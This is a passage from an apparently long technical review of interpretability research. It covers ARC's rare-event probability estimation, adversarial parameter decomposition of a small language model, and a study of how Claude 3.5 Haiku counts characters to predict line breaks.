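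They tested it on ReLU networks with random weights, 256 neurons per layer and Gaussian inputs. For the same amount of computation, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. In networks with eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

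The method did particularly well on rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold with a relative error under 30%, even when that probability was about 1 in 570,000. A sampler with the same budget would almost certainly not see the event. This matters to ARC because it hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

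Trained networks are a much harder case, because their weights contain structure that the approximation for random weights ignores. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and there is none for web text. Wu and colleagues leave both problems open. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton, one of the paper's authors, described earlier experiments on language models with one to four layers. The best methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs treated the model as a black box, though methods that used the network's internals still did better than plain sampling.

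An earlier ARC paper combines deduction with latent variables. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, model each layer as

h = Bz + ε

where the entries of z are independent and ε is Gaussian noise. This resembles one region of an MFA, except that the latents needn't be Gaussian. Given such a model of one layer, the method finds the B and the latent distributions that best describe the next layer, without running the network on any input.

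It can do this because the value of h along any direction is a sum of independent contributions. Suppose two latents are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and contribute 2 and 1 along some direction when they equal 1. Ignoring noise, their sum s is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4. If the network computes ReLU(s − 2), the result is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Similar calculations in a few directions at a time give the whole training loss of the next layer's model. That model then becomes the starting point for the layer after it.

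Christiano and colleagues also show that the loss of a standard SAE is a special case of the loss for this type of model. The sparsity penalty corresponds to assuming that the latents are independent and exponentially distributed, and the reconstruction error corresponds to Gaussian noise. SAEs are therefore closer to density models than they appear, although a standard SAE learns its dictionary from samples and doesn't use the network's weights.

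The method is a proof of concept. Real features are often correlated, which breaks the independence assumption. Each step can apply a nonlinear function in only one direction, so a layer with 4,000 neurons would take 4,000 steps, and the errors would accumulate. Even when a layer leaves its input unchanged, the learned model of its output can differ from the model of its input. The loss also gives no extra weight to rare events, which were the original reason for the work.

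ARC does not expect these deductions to make sense to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has an explanation, about as long as its parameters or shorter, that an algorithm can use to estimate average outputs at least as well as sampling can in the same time. The explanation may be as hard for a person to read as the network, but it can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. For example, if an output is dangerous only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, then the probability of a dangerous output is 10⁻¹⁸. An algorithm that uses their independence needs only about three million samples to estimate this, while direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

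A deduced distribution explains more than a fitted one by Woodward's standard, because it predicts how the output would change if the inputs or weights were different. But people may still be unable to use it to identify the intermediate variables the network computes, because a list of thousands of cumulants can give the correct mean without identifying any concepts.

### Decomposing the weights

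Parameter decomposition aims to give a readable description of a network by dividing its weights into parts. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated which parts mattered for an input by measuring how sensitive the output was to each one. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, removes parts at random instead. Researchers used both mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, dividing every matrix except those that convert tokens to vectors and back.

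They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads the activation along the direction V_c and writes the result along U_c. If one piece reads only the first entry of an activation and another reads only the second, the second piece contributes nothing on the activation (3, 0), so removing it, wholly or partly, doesn't change the output. The pieces are trained so that any one input needs only a few of them and the rest can be removed in any combination.

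Because the output must stay the same when unneeded pieces are removed "in any combination", two pieces that cancel each other out both count as needed. For example, if one piece adds 5 to the score of an answer on some input and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score. The condition also rules out a trivial solution, which is to invent a separate piece for each training text that produces the right output by itself, and remove all the others. This would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, but it would amount to a lookup table. It fails the condition because the outputs would change if some of the other pieces were left in.

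To apply the condition, a second network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. Training multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. A needed piece has g = 1 and stays unchanged, while an unneeded piece has g = 0 and can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. The stochastic method draws these numbers at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the numbers that change the output most, so they call their version adversarial parameter decomposition.

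The model ended up using about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 needed at each token. The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model when the remainder Δ is left out. The last column gives the fraction of the original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
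| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so the pieces marked as needed are missing much of what it learned on the way to 2.71. The decomposition also fails when a search looks for the most damaging strengths for the supposedly unneeded pieces. The KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of these pieces do matter. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a strong enough search can exploit random interference between unused pieces, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

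Their comparison with transcoders is relevant to Apollo's doubt. The number of latents a transcoder used rose almost in proportion to the size of its dictionary, whereas their decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces even when they varied the number available eightfold. The number of latents in a transcoder thus reflects the researcher's settings more than the network. The decomposition also needed fewer active units for a given loss when each method was trained with its usual objective, but this advantage disappeared when they matched the objectives.

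Unlike a density model of single activations, the pieces can describe how information moves between positions. In one attention layer, a query piece and a key piece act together across several attention heads to make tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, but removing other query pieces did not.

In another test, the model had to close the bracket in "< u , v" and gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces from its MLPs lowered this to 0.046, and much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols. A graph of 14 pieces was enough to predict ">" when all other pieces were switched off. The graph failed completely when the researchers chose the strengths of the other pieces adversarially, so a small set of pieces can be sufficient to produce an answer and still explain it very incompletely.

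The researchers also hand-edited a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, changing its write direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with less effect elsewhere. They chose this task because the model had pieces devoted to it, so the result shows what is possible in a favourable case.

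Even with the weights included, the graphs aren't yet an algorithm. They show how strongly one piece influences another but not the functions that combine the pieces, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues state that "we have not yet explained the network's computational graph". Their importances also depend on the corpus. A hidden pathway that is inactive on every training text would count as unneeded everywhere, although someone could still inspect its weights.

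In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose activations and weights together. Their method ties each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features it reads or writes, which narrows the many possible ways of dividing the weights. It also trains each piece to reproduce what happens at its own matrix, so the learning signal doesn't have to come from the final output. They applied the method to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times as large as the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and recovered mechanisms behind the name task from the dispute over subspace patching.

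A density model could supply the activation side of such a method. For an activation in region k of an MFA, the response of a piece with read direction V is

Vᵀh = Vᵀμₖ + VᵀWₖz + Vᵀε

The first term shows how strongly the piece responds to the region as a whole, and the second shows which changes within the region affect it. This would also help with the arbitrary choice of axes, because the vector WₖᵀV gives the one latent direction the piece responds to. If this vector were close to zero for every later piece that matters, the variation inside the region would probably be a feature of the activations only. A full test would still need interventions, since later layers can amplify a weak response.

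### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how descriptions of activations and weights can work together. The paper studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The tokens the model receives don't include their length in characters, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, needs ten including the space. The model correctly predicts a line break.

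The researchers first tried to understand this with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They didn't know that the model kept the character count and the line width as separate variables, or that it stored the width only at the line breaks. They then started from a dictionary of ten million sparse crosscoder features. An attribution graph built from these features showed that some were active when the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long, and others when the current line had reached 35 to 50 characters. Both groups of features fed into others that detect when the end of the line is near.

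The researchers first found ten features that together covered the range of character counts. Neighbouring features overlapped, which suggested that they were dividing up a continuous curve. To see the curve, the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 in text they had wrapped themselves. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe can also predict the count from the activations, with an R² of 0.985, but this result on its own would wrongly suggest a straight line.

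The curve alone doesn't reveal what the model does with the count. For that, the researchers used the weights of attention heads. A simplified version with a circle shows the principle. Place a count of i characters at an angle of 2i degrees and a line width of k characters at 2k degrees. If a head's weights rotate the count by 16 degrees before comparing the two, the attention score is proportional to

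cos(2(k − i − 8)°)

This score is highest when eight characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 80 characters wide. If the model stored the character count and the line width along a straight line, the score would be proportional to their product and would keep growing with the count. In Haiku, multiplying the two curves by the head's query and key weights lined up each count with a slightly larger width, but another head in the same layer did not do this. The output of one such head doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

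The researchers then intervened on the activations to test whether the model uses these variables. Removing the six-dimensional subspace mainly hurt predictions where the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the activation that encodes the count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" in records of code changes, where a line's count can start after them. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive pairs often diverted the heads' attention too.

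The candidates and the shape of the curve came from the distribution of activations, and the weights showed how the model compares one curve with the other. Interventions showed that the comparison affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues didn't fit a density model, and they needed the true count at every token to find their curve. An MFA might place its regions along the same curve without the counts.

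Naming the regions might still be hard. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated part of the study on open models and found SAE features with similar ranges of character positions. Automatic descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues had the same trouble when they read text that activated their features, and recognised the differences between the features only after testing them on text with known line widths. They still don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.
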